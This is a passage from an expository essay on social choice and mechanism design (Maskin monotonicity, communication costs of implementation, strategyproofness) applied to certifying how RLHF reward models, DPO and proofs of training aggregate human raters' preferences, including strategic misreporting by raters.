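Suppose everyone reports the same alternative x and the same false profile. A dissenter can get any alternative that the false profile ranks no higher than x for them. If they actually prefer one of these alternatives to x, they can expose the lie by asking for it. If nobody prefers any of them to x, then x has not fallen below any alternative in the move from the false profile to the true one, so Maskin monotonicity ensures that the rule selects x anyway. When people's reports disagree, all but at most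 one person can get any result they like by choosing a suitable number. The reports can then be an equilibrium only if the result is already the favourite of all those people, in which case the no-veto-power condition ensures that the rule selects it.

A rule can be implementable without satisfying the no-veto-power condition. For example, a rule that accepts any alternative nobody likes less than the status quo gives everyone a veto, but a simple game implements it. Everyone names an alternative, and the status quo remains unless they all name the same one. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) credits Moore and Repullo with closing the gap between Maskin's necessary and sufficient conditions in 1990. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes Danilov's later necessary and sufficient condition for three or more people, which strengthens Maskin monotonicity.

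### What a strategic group has to communicate

Maskin's game requires each participant to describe everyone's preferences. Segal (2010), in *Nash implementation with little communication*, asked how much of this information is necessary. Every Nash equilibrium is a budget equilibrium, so an announcer could certify the result by publishing everyone's equilibrium messages. A game in which each participant sends one message, all at the same time, therefore needs at least as much communication as a certificate.

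Segal's one-stage game comes close to this minimum for intersection monotonic rules with no veto power. Two participants replace the announcer, and each describes a complete budget equilibrium. Everyone also names an alternative and a number. If all the messages agree, the group adopts the proposal. A lone dissenter gets the alternative they name only if it lies in their budget set as someone else described it. In all other cases, the numbers determine the outcome, as in Maskin's game. The total communication is twice the length of a certificate, plus one alternative and one number from each participant.

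Suppose three people want an efficient choice among 1,000 alternatives, which they may rank in any order. Naming one person's favourite would certify a single efficient alternative with few bits, but here the game must be able to reach every efficient alternative. A certificate for this takes about 1,593 bits, because the announcer has to assign every other alternative to someone's budget set. Segal's one-stage game takes about 3,200 bits and Maskin's about 77,000.

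Playing in stages reduces the communication much further. For rules defined by who can object, such as efficiency or the core, Segal describes a game with three stages:

1. Three of the participants each name an alternative, and everyone announces a number. If the three name the same alternative x and all the numbers are 1, the group adopts x.
2. If exactly one person departs from this pattern, they may challenge x with another alternative, y. They also secretly name a third alternative, z. The others learn what y is but not who proposed it.
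3. Those of the original three who are not the challenger each list the people whose budget sets contain y. If the lists agree, the result is y if the challenger is on them and x if not. If the lists differ, the result is z.

If more than one person departs from the pattern in the first stage, the numbers pick out someone to choose the result.

Each list must be long enough to rule out an objection. Under Pareto efficiency, it must name at least one person for every possible challenge, so every rival to x is in somebody's budget set. Suppose the group adopts x in equilibrium and the lists would always agree. Anyone who preferred a rival in their own budget set would have challenged x with it. So for every rival, at least one person does not prefer it to x, which makes x efficient. If the lists would disagree about some challenge, nearly everyone could use it to obtain any alternative they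 liked, so x can be an equilibrium outcome only if it is already the favourite of all but at most one person.

People mention at most five alternatives in any play of this game, three in the first stage and two in the second. Including the numbers and lists, the total is at most five alternatives plus 4N log₂ N bits for N people, with each logarithm rounded up. For three people and 1,000 alternatives, that is 74 bits. In an equilibrium where the group adopts x in the first stage, nobody describes any part of a budget set, because the budget sets exist only in people's plans for answering challenges and nobody makes a challenge.

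(The abstract that the IDEAS database lists for *Nash implementation with little communication* promises two stages, with at most two alternatives and one bit from each participant. The game in the published proof is the longer one. Segal notes that it can be shortened to two stages if people announce their possible challenges at the start, but they then have to name 2N + 3 alternatives.)

These savings do not contradict the theorem that every certificate for an intersection monotonic rule reveals budget sets. An outsider watching the three-stage game sees three people name x and everyone announce the number 1, but confused participants could do the same even if x were a bad choice. The outsider can trust the result only by assuming that the participants are in equilibrium. Segal concludes that selfishness alone does not force a group to reveal budget sets.

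### How much participants would need to know

The third stage shows how demanding this assumption is, because one mistake about one comparison is enough to break the mechanism. Suppose person 1 challenges a with b. Person 1 prefers b, while persons 2 and 3 prefer a. Person 2 knows this and lists persons 2 and 3. Person 3 wrongly believes that everyone prefers a, and lists all three. The lists differ, so person 1 can have any alternative.

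Colleagues on a committee might know one another's preferences, but the voters in a city do not. Segal observes that an honest group with this knowledge would hardly need to communicate, because the organiser could ask any one member for a good decision.

Maskin and Sjostrom say that assuming complete information is reasonable in some settings and not in others. They also doubt that people could learn to play an equilibrium by trial and error. Jordan showed in 1986 that gradual adjustment generally does not settle at an equilibrium in games that implement competitive market allocations. In repeated experiments, groups reached an equilibrium more often when players did not know one another's payoffs, perhaps because they could not work out how to manipulate each other.

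Economists have implemented many rules that are not Maskin monotonic by assuming more about how people play, for example that nobody uses a strategy when another is never worse and sometimes better. Kartik and Tercieux (2008) report in *Implementation with Evidence* that Maskin monotonicity is necessary again if such a game must also work when people are very slightly unsure of one another's preferences.

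### Making honesty the best choice whatever others do

A sincere report is a dominant strategy if it is at least as good for the person as any other report, whatever everyone else does. Participants then don't need to know anything about each other to decide what to report. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that a single-valued voting rule is a dictatorship if it allows every strict ranking, has at least three attainable alternatives, and makes sincerity a dominant strategy for everyone.

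The theorem follows from the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem if every such rule is Maskin monotonic. Suppose the rule selects x, and one voter's ranking then changes without x falling below anything. If the rule now selected some other alternative y, there would be two possibilities:

- The voter originally preferred y to x. They could then have gained by submitting the new ranking from the start.
- The voter originally preferred x to y, and so still does. They could then gain by going back to the old ranking.

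Sincere reporting would fail in either case, so the rule must still select x. Changing the other voters' rankings one at a time extends the result to everyone.

Single-peaked preferences help here, as they did for certificates. In the playground example, the median of the five favourite amounts is 30,000 euros. The voter whose favourite is 50,000 cannot raise the median by exaggerating, because they are already above it, and naming an amount below 30,000 could only lower it. Sincerity is a dominant strategy, but *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* notes that median rules may also have untruthful Nash equilibria with a different outcome. For example, if all five voters name 60,000, that becomes the median, and no voter can change it alone.

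### The communication cost of truthfulness

Payments can make people truthful, but the organiser needs information to calculate them. Fadel and Segal's *The communication cost of selfishness* (2009) compares the number of bits needed to reach a decision with honest participants and with selfish ones. One of its standards, ex post incentive compatibility, requires that following the procedure is best for each person even if they learn the others' preferences, provided the others follow it too.

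In one example, two people compete for one object. The first values it at 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the second at any amount from 0 to 5. If both are honest, the first can announce their value and the second can name the winner, which takes three bits. But those three bits do not reveal enough to keep the first person honest. The first person's payment can depend on their announcement only through who wins, or they would choose the cheapest announcement that gives the same result. Since the organiser learns nothing else about the second person's value, the first person must face one fixed price for winning.

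No fixed price ensures that the first person reports truthfully. If the price is 2.5 or less, a first person who values the object at 3 will claim 4 when the second values it at 3.5. If the price is more than 2.5, a first person who values the object at 2 will claim 1 when the second values it at 1.5, to avoid paying more than the object is worth to them. Fadel and Segal show that no three-bit procedure can be made truthful in this example, but a five-bit one can. In the five-bit procedure, the second person reports how high the first person's value must be for the first person to get the object, without hearing that value.

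This remedy works in general because everyone can announce in advance how they would respond to every possible message, which gives the organiser enough information to set the payments. But announcing all these responses can turn a procedure that uses b bits into one that uses 2ᵇ − 1 bits.

Preventing misreporting takes little extra communication when the rule maximises total value. After the group has found the best division, each person reports how much it is worth to them, and the organiser pays each person the sum of the others' reports. Each person's benefit then equals the total value, so nobody gains by steering the group to a worse division. Nobody gains by misreporting at the end either, because a person's report does not affect their own payment. For two bidders whose values have 1,024 possible levels, this adds only 20 bits, compared with the million numbers needed to divide 20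 objects. The payments are expensive, though, because with N people they add up to N − 1 times the total value.

Getting people to report truthfully can require far more communication when they are uncertain about each other and the organiser relies on that uncertainty. Fadel and Segal imagine a manager who wants one of k consequences and an expert who knows which of k actions leads to each. If both are honest, the manager names the consequence and the expert names the action, which takes 20 bits when there are 1,024 actions. But the expert has preferences about the actions, and will name the one they like best. The expert has no reason to lie if they must describe the whole list of actions and consequences before hearing what the manager wants, because all consequences are equally likely to the expert and every list therefore gives them the same chance of each action. Describing the list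 takes about 8,770 bits, and Fadel and Segal prove that any truthful procedure needs a comparable amount.

In *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness*, Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2020) settled an open question by proving that ex post incentives can require exponentially more communication, even with two people. In their example, Bob knows a string of n binary digits and does not care what happens. Alice has a position i in mind and can accept only outcome i or outcome i + 1. The rule chooses between these using Alice's preference and Bob's digit at position i. If Alice is honest, she can tell Bob her position and preference, and Bob can announce the outcome, which takes about 23 bits for a million digits.

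Payments make it much harder. If Bob's digit at position i is 1, the rule sometimes gives Alice outcome i even though outcome i + 1 is worth about 2ⁱ more to her. To stop her lying, the organiser must pay her about 2ⁱ more for outcome i than for outcome i + 1. If the digit is 0, the two payments must be almost equal. Adding up these payment differences from the first outcome to the last gives a number that encodes Bob's whole string.

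The payments for the first and last outcomes together therefore determine all n digits, so at least one of them must have 2^(n/2) or more possible values. Stating such a payment takes n/2 bits, or 500,000 for a string of a million digits. Even an announcer who knew everything would need that many bits, because a certificate for the payment has to contain the payment itself. A certificate for the decision alone still takes about 23 bits.

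Dominant strategies can require even more communication than ex post incentives. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) explains that ex post incentives only have to work when the other bidders act as if they had some possible set of values, while dominant strategies must also work when the others behave in ways that no possible values would explain.

Suppose one bidder publicly announces a value, a second bidder then announces theirs, and the higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid. The first bidder values the object at 7. If the second bidder plans to announce 9 after hearing 7 and 0 after hearing anything else, the first bidder should announce 6, which wins the object for a price of 0. A truthful second bidder would never follow this plan, whatever their value, so truthful bidding is still an ex post equilibrium, but it is not a dominant strategy.

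Rubinstein and colleagues constructed a rule for which moving from ex post incentives to dominant strategies increases communication exponentially. They also showed that neither step can increase communication by more than that. The problem also arises under less contrived rules. *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (2026) reports an earlier proof about auctions in which bidders treat the objects as substitutes. Finding the division with the highest total value takes a manageable amount of communication with ex post incentives, but an exponential amount if sincerity must be a dominant strategy.

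### Small preferences for honesty

All these results assume that people will say anything that benefits them. Kartik and Tercieux studied a model in which people still know one another's preferences, but at least one of them slightly dislikes making a false statement about the situation. With three or more people, every single-valued rule can then be implemented in Nash equilibrium, as long as no possible result is ever the favourite of everyone or of all but one person.

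The five voters show why a slight dislike of lying helps. Suppose the truth is Ballots 1 but, in a game like Maskin's, everyone claims that it is Ballots 2 and proposes a. If voters don't mind lying, none of them has a reason to expose the false consensus. Voters 1, 2 and 3 get their favourite, and voters 4 and 5 can't get anything better than a by dissenting, because the false profile describes their preferences correctly. A voter who slightly dislikes lying would rather tell the truth if the result stayed the same. The organiser can use this departure to break up the false equilibrium.

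A tiny dislike of lying would help much less in an ordinary Borda election, because it would not outweigh the better winner that voters 1 and 2 get by misreporting. The organiser has to replace the ballot with a game designed so that this dislike decides what voters report. The condition about favourites also excludes elections in which voters may have any ranking, since four of the five might put the same candidate first. The condition is easier to meet when the decision includes dividing money, because most people would then always want a larger share.

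### Hard evidence

People can sometimes prove what they say. *Implementation with partial provability* (Ben-Porath and Lipman, 2012) gives the example of playing the piano. A pianist can prove they can play by playing, but someone who cannot play has no way to prove that, because a pianist could also hit keys at random. What a person can prove therefore depends on the facts, and an organiser can use this.

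Evidence allows a rule to depend on more than preferences. In an injury lawsuit, the plaintiff always wants more compensation and the defendant always wants to pay less, whatever the damage was. If neither can prove anything, any given game between them has the same equilibria regardless of the damage, so no game can match compensation to damage. When preferences never change, a rule can work only if, for any two situations that call for different decisions, somebody can prove different things in each.

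Ben-Porath and Lipman show that this condition is also sufficient, whatever people's preferences are, if there are at least three participants and the organiser can threaten or promise small payments. Nobody makes or receives these payments in equilibrium. All participants must know the facts, but they need to know very little about one another's preferences, which removes one of the least realistic assumptions of Maskin's game. The result holds even if participants can forge evidence, provided that forgery costs them something.

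Asking for documents suits rules that depend on facts such as income, injuries or where a child lives. A school applicant can prove their address but not which school they prefer, and voters 1 and 2 have no document that shows whether they really rank b above c.

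## A language model trained on human comparisons

People who compare a chatbot's answers cannot document their tastes either, so a certificate about the chatbot's training has to start from the choices they reported. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual training method, raters choose between two responses to a prompt and the company fits its reward model to these choices (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, 2024).

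The method assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single true reward function, plus some noise. But raters often disagree because their preferences differ, and fitting one reward model to all their choices then combines those preferences under some rule, whether or not the company has chosen one. An outsider who wants to certify the chatbot has to find out what that rule is at each step.

The first step is only to count how many comparisons each answer wins. Suppose the five people with Ballots 1 each compare every pair of the answers a, b and c once. Three of them rank the answers a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. Answer a beats b by 3 to 2 and c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 5 to 0. Answer a therefore has six wins, b has seven and c has two, which are also their Borda scores. The company can publish the counts, or commit to the file of comparisons and publish a succinct proof that it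 counted the wins correctly.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn wins into scores, companies usually use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output i a score rᵢ and assumes that a rater prefers i to j with probability

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(rⱼ − rᵢ)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so one output's score can be set to zero.

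The company looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. It works with the logarithm of that probability, which is a sum with one term for each comparison. If rᵢ rises slightly, the term for each comparison that i won grows at the rate 1 − pᵢⱼ, and the term for each comparison that i lost shrinks at the rate pᵢⱼ. Added together, these rates equal the number of comparisons i won minus the number the model expects it to win. At the best scores, nothing can be gained by moving rᵢ in either direction, so for every output

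Wᵢ = Σ nᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ, summed over all other outputs j,

where Wᵢ is the number of comparisons i won and nᵢⱼ is the number of times raters compared i with j. Each output's expected wins must equal its observed wins.

For Ballots 1, the solution is a score of 0 for a, about 0.31 for b and about −1.24 for c.

| | Against a | Against b | Against c | Expected wins | Observed wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
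| a | | 2.12 | 3.88 | 6 | 6 |
| b | 2.88 | | 4.12 | 7 | 7 |
| c | 1.12 | 0.88 | | 2 | 2 |

The totals match, but none of the individual entries do. The model gives b a 58 percent chance of beating a, but only two of the five raters prefer b to a. Answer b gets the highest score because all five raters prefer it to c, whereas two prefer c to a.

These equations provide a certificate, because any scores that satisfy all of them are the best possible ones. This follows because the logarithm of the probability is a concave function of the scores, so it has no separate lower peaks where a search could get stuck. An outsider can check the equations using only the scores, each output's total wins and the number of times each pair met, without knowing how the company found the scores or who won each pairing. With the scores above, rounded to two decimal places, every expected total is within 0.01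 of the observed one.

The equations have no solution if some output wins all its comparisons. If all five raters put b first, b would have ten wins out of ten, but its expected wins under the model are always below ten, however high its score. The company can solve this by subtracting a small penalty, such as λrᵢ²/2 for each output, from the quantity it maximises. The certificate then has to show that each output's observed wins minus its expected wins equals λrᵢ.

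### When the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose raters compare every pair of outputs equally often. If one output has a higher score than another, the model gives it a higher chance of beating each common opponent and a better than even chance of beating the other output. It therefore has more expected wins, and so more observed wins. The scores thus rank the outputs by total wins, which is the Borda order if every rater judges every pair.

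Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that the Bradley–Terry model implicitly applies the Borda count when choices depend on something missing from the data, such as who the rater is. Their paper, which circulated in 2023 and appeared at a conference in 2024, brought the result to AI research. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) traces it to 2009 work by Anderson and colleagues. The Borda count is not Maskin monotonic, so budget sets cannot certify this ordering, but the fitting equations can because they start from recorded choices.

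The match no longer holds if raters see some pairs more often than others. Suppose the company considers c a weak answer and has its raters compare a with b three times as often as the other pairs. Nobody's preferences change, so a wins 9 of its comparisons with b and loses 6.

| | Wins of a | Wins of b | Wins of c | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | 6 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0.31 | −1.24 |
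| a and b three times as often | 12 | 11 | 2 | 0 | −0.12 | −1.45 |

Now a leads. If raters compared a with b exactly twice as often as the other pairs, the two answers would tie. The fitting equations hold in every case, so the certificate can be valid whichever answer wins. If the company had never generated c, a would also have led, by 3 to 2.

Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, describes uneven sampling as common. Companies may collect more comparisons of long or controversial responses, and different groups of raters may judge different pairs. A claim that the scores follow the Borda count is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which outputs the raters saw, how often they saw each pair, and which raters judged each pair.

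### Reward models that generalise

Giving each output a separate score is useful only for a fixed list of outputs. A chatbot can write far more responses than anyone could compare, so companies use reward models that can score responses that were not in their training data. These models represent each response as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate a score from it. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers.

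Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that the best-fitting weighted sum can reverse a preference that all the raters share. Hollender and Kraiczy simplified their example to four responses, and the numbers below use the same idea. Raters 1 and 2 care only about a response's first feature, and rater 3 cares only about its second. All three compare every pair.

| Output | First feature | Second feature | Wins | Reward |
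|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| p′ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 | −0.02 |
| q | 1 | −3 | 5 | 0.44 |
| s | 10 | −9 | 6 | 0.85 |

All three raters prefer p′ to p, because it is slightly better on both features. If each output had a separate score, p′ would score well above p, with five wins to two. But the best weighted sum multiplies the first feature by about −0.07 and the second by about −0.17, so it gives p the higher reward.

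This happens because the model has only two weights to fit all the comparisons. Raters 1 and 2 outvote rater 3 on whether q and s are better than p, and these outputs are far apart, so a small change in either weight greatly affects the fit. The weights that fit these disputed comparisons make both features count against a response. The outputs p and p′ are so close together that the raters' unanimous preference between them hardly affects the fit.

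A certificate still exists for this reward model. For each of the two features, the total amount by which the preferred responses exceeded the rejected ones must equal the total expected under the model. The objective is still concave, so weights that satisfy both equations maximize it. The certificate would be sound even though all the raters reject the result it certifies.

A more flexible reward model can still reverse unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitable limits on their parameters. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the type of network behind language models. The proofs use worst-case constructions, so they don't show how often real reward models reverse unanimous preferences.

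*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a survey of voting rules that computers learn from data, lists respect for unanimous preferences among the properties of the Bradley–Terry objective. This is correct if each output has its own score and raters compare all pairs equally often, but the example shows that it need not hold for reward models that share a few weights among all outputs.

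Better data can restore the property for weighted sums. The difference between two embeddings is an arrow with a direction and a length. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if the arrows in the data all have the same length and point in every direction equally often, the best weighted sum never reverses a unanimous preference, provided at least two raters have different tastes. In the example, the lengths range from 0.14 to 13.5. A company could rescale the arrows to the same length, but covering all directions evenly may require new comparisons. Even with such data, the reward model can disagree with a majority whose preferences a weighted sum could have matched.

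The outsider also loses the simple certificate when the model is a neural network, because the objective is no longer concave in the network's weights. Weights that no small change can improve may still be far from the best. An outsider could check that the network predicts the recorded choices well, but not that it predicts them at least as well as every other network of the same kind.

### From the reward model to the chatbot

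Even if the reward model is exactly right, the chatbot might not give the response with the highest reward, because companies usually penalise it for moving too far from its behaviour before this stage of training. In the standard version, training would ideally make the probability of each response proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty.

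Suppose the chatbot originally gives answer a 60 percent of the time, b 10 percent and c 30 percent, and the rewards are the scores for Ballots 1.

| Answer | Reward | Before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 60% | 73% | 22% |
| b | 0.31 | 10% | 16% | 78% |
| c | −1.24 | 30% | 11% | 0% |

With the stronger penalty, the chatbot usually gives answer a, although b has the highest reward. Real training may also stop before it reaches these probabilities. Either way, the result is a lottery over answers, so an outsider can learn almost nothing from one answer about which rule the company followed. The outsider could estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times, but to draw any conclusion about the rule, they would also need to know β and how the chatbot behaved before training.

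Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the chatbot's own probabilities to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. β times the logarithm of the factor by which a response's probability changes replaces its score, so the ideal result is the same as in the table. Stanford's chapter claims that DPO raises the probability of each response in proportion to its Borda score. Its derivation supports only the weaker conclusion that responses with higher Borda scores get larger increases. In the last column, the probability of b grows 21 times as much as that of a, relative to their starting values, although their Borda scores are seven and six.

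### Proofs of training

A cryptographic proof of training shows that the company obtained its model by running a public algorithm on a committed dataset. It doesn't show that the model is the best possible fit, so it doesn't need the missing equations. Like other succinct proofs, it can keep the data and the model's weights secret. But producing the proof takes a lot of computation, because it has to cover every training step, in which the algorithm runs the model forwards, works backwards to find how each weight should change, and updates the weights.

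The first systems handled very small models. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports on a 2023 system for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. One pass over about 262,000 items took 72 seconds and produced a 350-megabyte proof. A 2024 system covered a single training step of a simplified version of VGG-11, an image-recognition network, with ten million parameters. Proving that step took about 15 minutes, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take more than three months. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) concludes that even the most efficient general-purpose proof systems cannot handle training a machine learning model without significant optimisation.

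Later work has concentrated on fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, prove that every part of a LoRA training step, including the updates, was computed correctly, and report experiments on models with up to 13 billion parameters. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, describe proofs that a model came from a public starting point through a declared training program and a committed dataset. They also enforce quotas on the data cryptographically, and consider the approach feasible today for this kind of fine-tuning.

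Liang and colleagues also reach 13 billion parameters, but they prove something different. Their protocol runs as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a measure of performance and a range of acceptable values.
2. The company commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test data, which the company can no longer tailor the model to.
4. The company proves what value the committed model achieves on those data.

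The computation required does not depend on how long the model was trained, because the proof does not cover training. For the largest model, producing the proof took 131 seconds, and checking proofs took less than half a second. These times come from benchmarks of the model's main operations, not from a complete audit.

An auditor could use this protocol to collect new comparisons and require a proof of how well the committed reward model predicts them. Accurate predictions would show that the model generalises, but would not identify a voting rule. On Ballots 1, for example, the fitted scores predict the wrong majority between a and b, even though no other scores would make the choices more probable.

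A proof that covers the training itself could also show that the company used all the comparisons it had committed to and did not quietly drop those from some raters. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit in which the company first commits to its data and model and proves that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can then request any calculation on the data and model, with a proof that the answer is correct. An auditor could ask for the win totals and the number of times each pair was compared, which are the quantities the fitting equations need.

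But a proof of training only shows which program the company ran. Even if the program overrules unanimous raters, as in the example with p and p′, the proof will confirm that the company ran it correctly. Companies may also object to disclosing how they train their models. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* points out that these proofs do not hide the training process, which is often a trade secret, because anyone who checks a proof has to know which algorithm it covers.

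An option that takes less computation is to have an auditor repeat the training and compare results, as *Optimistic Verifiable Training* does. The auditor then has to see the data, and everyone else has to trust the auditor. The last step is to verify that the model users talk to is the certified one. Liang and colleagues mention several systems that prove a committed model produced a particular response, so a company could in principle attach such a proof to each answer.

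### Asking raters to check budget sets

Segal's theorems suggest a different approach, although this is an inference from his work, and neither he nor the AI researchers above have tested it. The company could propose a response to a prompt and ask each rater whether any response on a short list is better. Conitzer and colleagues note that most versions of the training method already ask people to choose from a small, explicit set of responses, so the task would be familiar. The raters' answers would certify the response directly, regardless of how the reward model worked.

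Pareto efficiency, majority rule and the core would qualify for this kind of certificate, but the Borda count would not. Bradley–Terry scores follow the Borda count, so a company that wanted such a certificate would have to give up that rule.

Chooi and colleagues propose the proportional veto core for group statements. Moving a statement up people's rankings never gives anyone new grounds to block it, so the rule is Maskin monotonic and budget sets can certify its results. But budget sets may disclose more than necessary. With two people and three statements, for example, each person can block only their last choice, so the rule is the same as the earlier "anything but the worst" rule.

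How much each rater must read depends on the social choice rule. Suppose there are 101 raters and 20 responses of 200 words each, one of which is the proposal. Under majority rule, each of the 19 rivals needs 51 confirmations, or 969 in total. If the company can share these out evenly, each rater compares the proposal with about ten rivals and reads 2,200 words, which takes about nine minutes at 240 words a minute. Pareto efficiency, a much weaker claim, requires only one confirmation per rival, so 19 raters could each make a single comparison.

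The certificate would cover only one prompt and the rivals on the list. Even if responses were limited to 50 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10²⁰⁰ of them, so no list could be complete. To cover many prompts, the company could use random sampling, as in an election audit. After the company has committed to the chatbot, an auditor would pick 149 prompts at random. If all 149 responses pass, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that responses to at least 98 percent of prompts would pass against rivals chosen in the same way. Each of the 101 raters would need to read for about 22 hours, which would be expensive but not unreasonable for a widely used model.

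### Certifying a chosen rule

An and Du list the general problem as unsolved. They ask whether anyone can certify, after training, that an alignment procedure follows a chosen principle for combining preferences. The certificate would have to hold under realistic assumptions about where the candidate responses come from and how the prompts change once people use the model. They also ask whether anyone can certify, without relying on a finite number of tests, that a neural network trained to act as a voting rule has properties such as treating all voters alike.

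Tests alone can be misleading. An and Du describe experiments by Hornischer and Terzopoulou in which neural networks accurately reproduced the winners of a known voting rule, yet often violated the principles that define it. A principle may matter only in rare profiles, which the training data hardly ever include. Certification has made some progress for auctions. In 2020, Curry and colleagues developed tools that check trained networks for incentives to misreport, though these tools work only in restricted settings.

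Another approach is to choose the rule first and then design a training objective for it. An, Duaa and Du did this in a 2026 paper, using smooth versions of several voting rules, including Kemeny's. On Ballots 1, the ranking a, b, c has the fewest disagreements, with four, compared with five for b, a, c. A company that used the smooth Kemeny objective could therefore expect a to come first, as the majority wants. But this objective is not concave, so checking that no small change to the scores improves it no longer proves that the scores are the best. With many outputs, there is probably no short proof, as in Kemeny elections with many candidates. The Bradley–Terry model is much easier to certify, but its objective puts b first on these ballots.

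### Disclosing the rule

A certificate is useful only if the company has said what the certificate is supposed to prove. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, proposed that developers state their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a model to its users. Two companies could hire raters with the same preferences and still train models that behave differently, because they combine those preferences differently. An auditor could not explain the difference without knowing the rules. According to Mishra, developers such as OpenAI did not report their voting rules in model cards at the time.

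Naming the rule in a model card would not be enough. In the examples above, the same five people put either a or b first depending on how often they compared the two, and the chatbot then gave b either 16 or 78 percent of the time depending on β. A useful entry would also say who the raters were, where the responses came from, how often raters saw each pair, what kind of reward model the company fitted, and how strongly it held the chatbot to its earlier behaviour.

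Companies can also publish the preferences themselves. In 2025 OpenAI released data from a collective alignment project in which it asked members of the public how its models should behave. Outsiders can apply several voting rules to such data and see where the results differ. To certify a model, they would also need to know which rule the company meant to apply and have evidence that the published data shaped the model's weights.

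Disclosure also leaves open who chooses the rule. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) observes that a small number of people usually make the important design choices in AI development. The paper proposes treating the deployed system as a social choice function and asking how it responds to changes in the preferences of the people it affects. It applies the same approach to earlier decisions, such as which data to collect and whether to build the system at all. Raters who compare finished responses have no say in these earlier decisions, so a certificate based on their comparisons cannot cover them.

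## Insincere feedback in AI training

Raters who care how the finished chatbot behaves have the same reasons to misreport their preferences as voters do. When the five people with Ballots 1 compare answers a, b and c, raters 1 and 2, who like a best, can make it rank first by falsely claiming to prefer c to b, as voters 1 and 2 could under the Borda count. The Bradley–Terry equations can still be solved with the false comparisons, and a proof of training would confirm that the company used all of them.

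Carelessness has a different effect. If rater 1 clicks at random, each answer gets an average of one win from that rater. On average, a has five wins instead of six, while b still has seven, so rater 1's favorite answer falls further behind. Raters can also make honest mistakes, such as overlooking a false claim in a response. Raters who simply disagree report their preferences correctly, and the company has to decide how to combine them.

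A strategic rater's ranking depends on how the company will use it. Raters 1 and 2 would have no reason to hide their preference for b over c if the company chose the answer that most raters put first. But nobody can tell from the file alone that they hid it, because an honest rater might also rank the answers a, c, b.

### What one rater can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) treats insincere feedback as a mechanism design problem. In its model, k raters each judge a fixed set of n pairs of responses. A response is a list of features, and a rater's reward for it is a weighted sum of those features. Honest raters choose with the Bradley–Terry probabilities given by their true weights, while dishonest raters choose as if they had other weights. Each rater wants the chatbot whose responses score highest under their own true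 weights. A training method is strategyproof if honesty is a dominant strategy for every rater.

A small example shows how a method can fail this test. Response d has half a unit of each of two features, and response e has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. Rater 1 cares only about the first feature and rater 2 only about the second.

| | Reward for d | Reward for e |
|---|---|---|
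| Rater 1, honest | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2, honest | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Rater 1, misreporting | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if rater 1 misreports | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A method that maximises the raters' average reward should choose d. If rater 1 claims to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the method chooses e instead, and rater 1 gains a quarter of a point. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this example to show that raters can manipulate a published method that maximises average reward. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to maximise the worst-off rater's reward.

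The damage can be much greater. In a ten-rater version of the paper's worst case, nine raters value one response at about 1 each, and the tenth values it at 0. The tenth values a second response at 0.01, and the others value it at 0. The second response also has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about. If the tenth rater claims to care about that feature nine times as strongly as the others care about anything, the second response narrowly wins, and the total reward falls from about 9 to 0.01. The company could prevent this particular outcome by limiting how strong a preference it will accept, so that one rater could not outweigh nine.

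### The price of strategyproofness

Without further assumptions, a company that rules out manipulation by raters risks a very poor result. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method sometimes achieves no more than 1/k of the possible reward, which is 1 percent for 100 raters.

The proof gives each response its own feature so that raters can rank the responses in any order. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method that can choose among three or more responses must then always pick the favourite of one rater, the dictator. Suppose there are k raters, and the dictator values one response at 1 and a second at just under 1, while everyone else values the second at 1 and the first at almost nothing. The method picks the first response, which has a total value of about 1, although the second has a total value of almost k.

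Choosing the dictator at random does not improve the worst case. If each rater has a different favourite but they all share a second choice that they like almost as much, the lottery never selects that second choice.

### Taking the median

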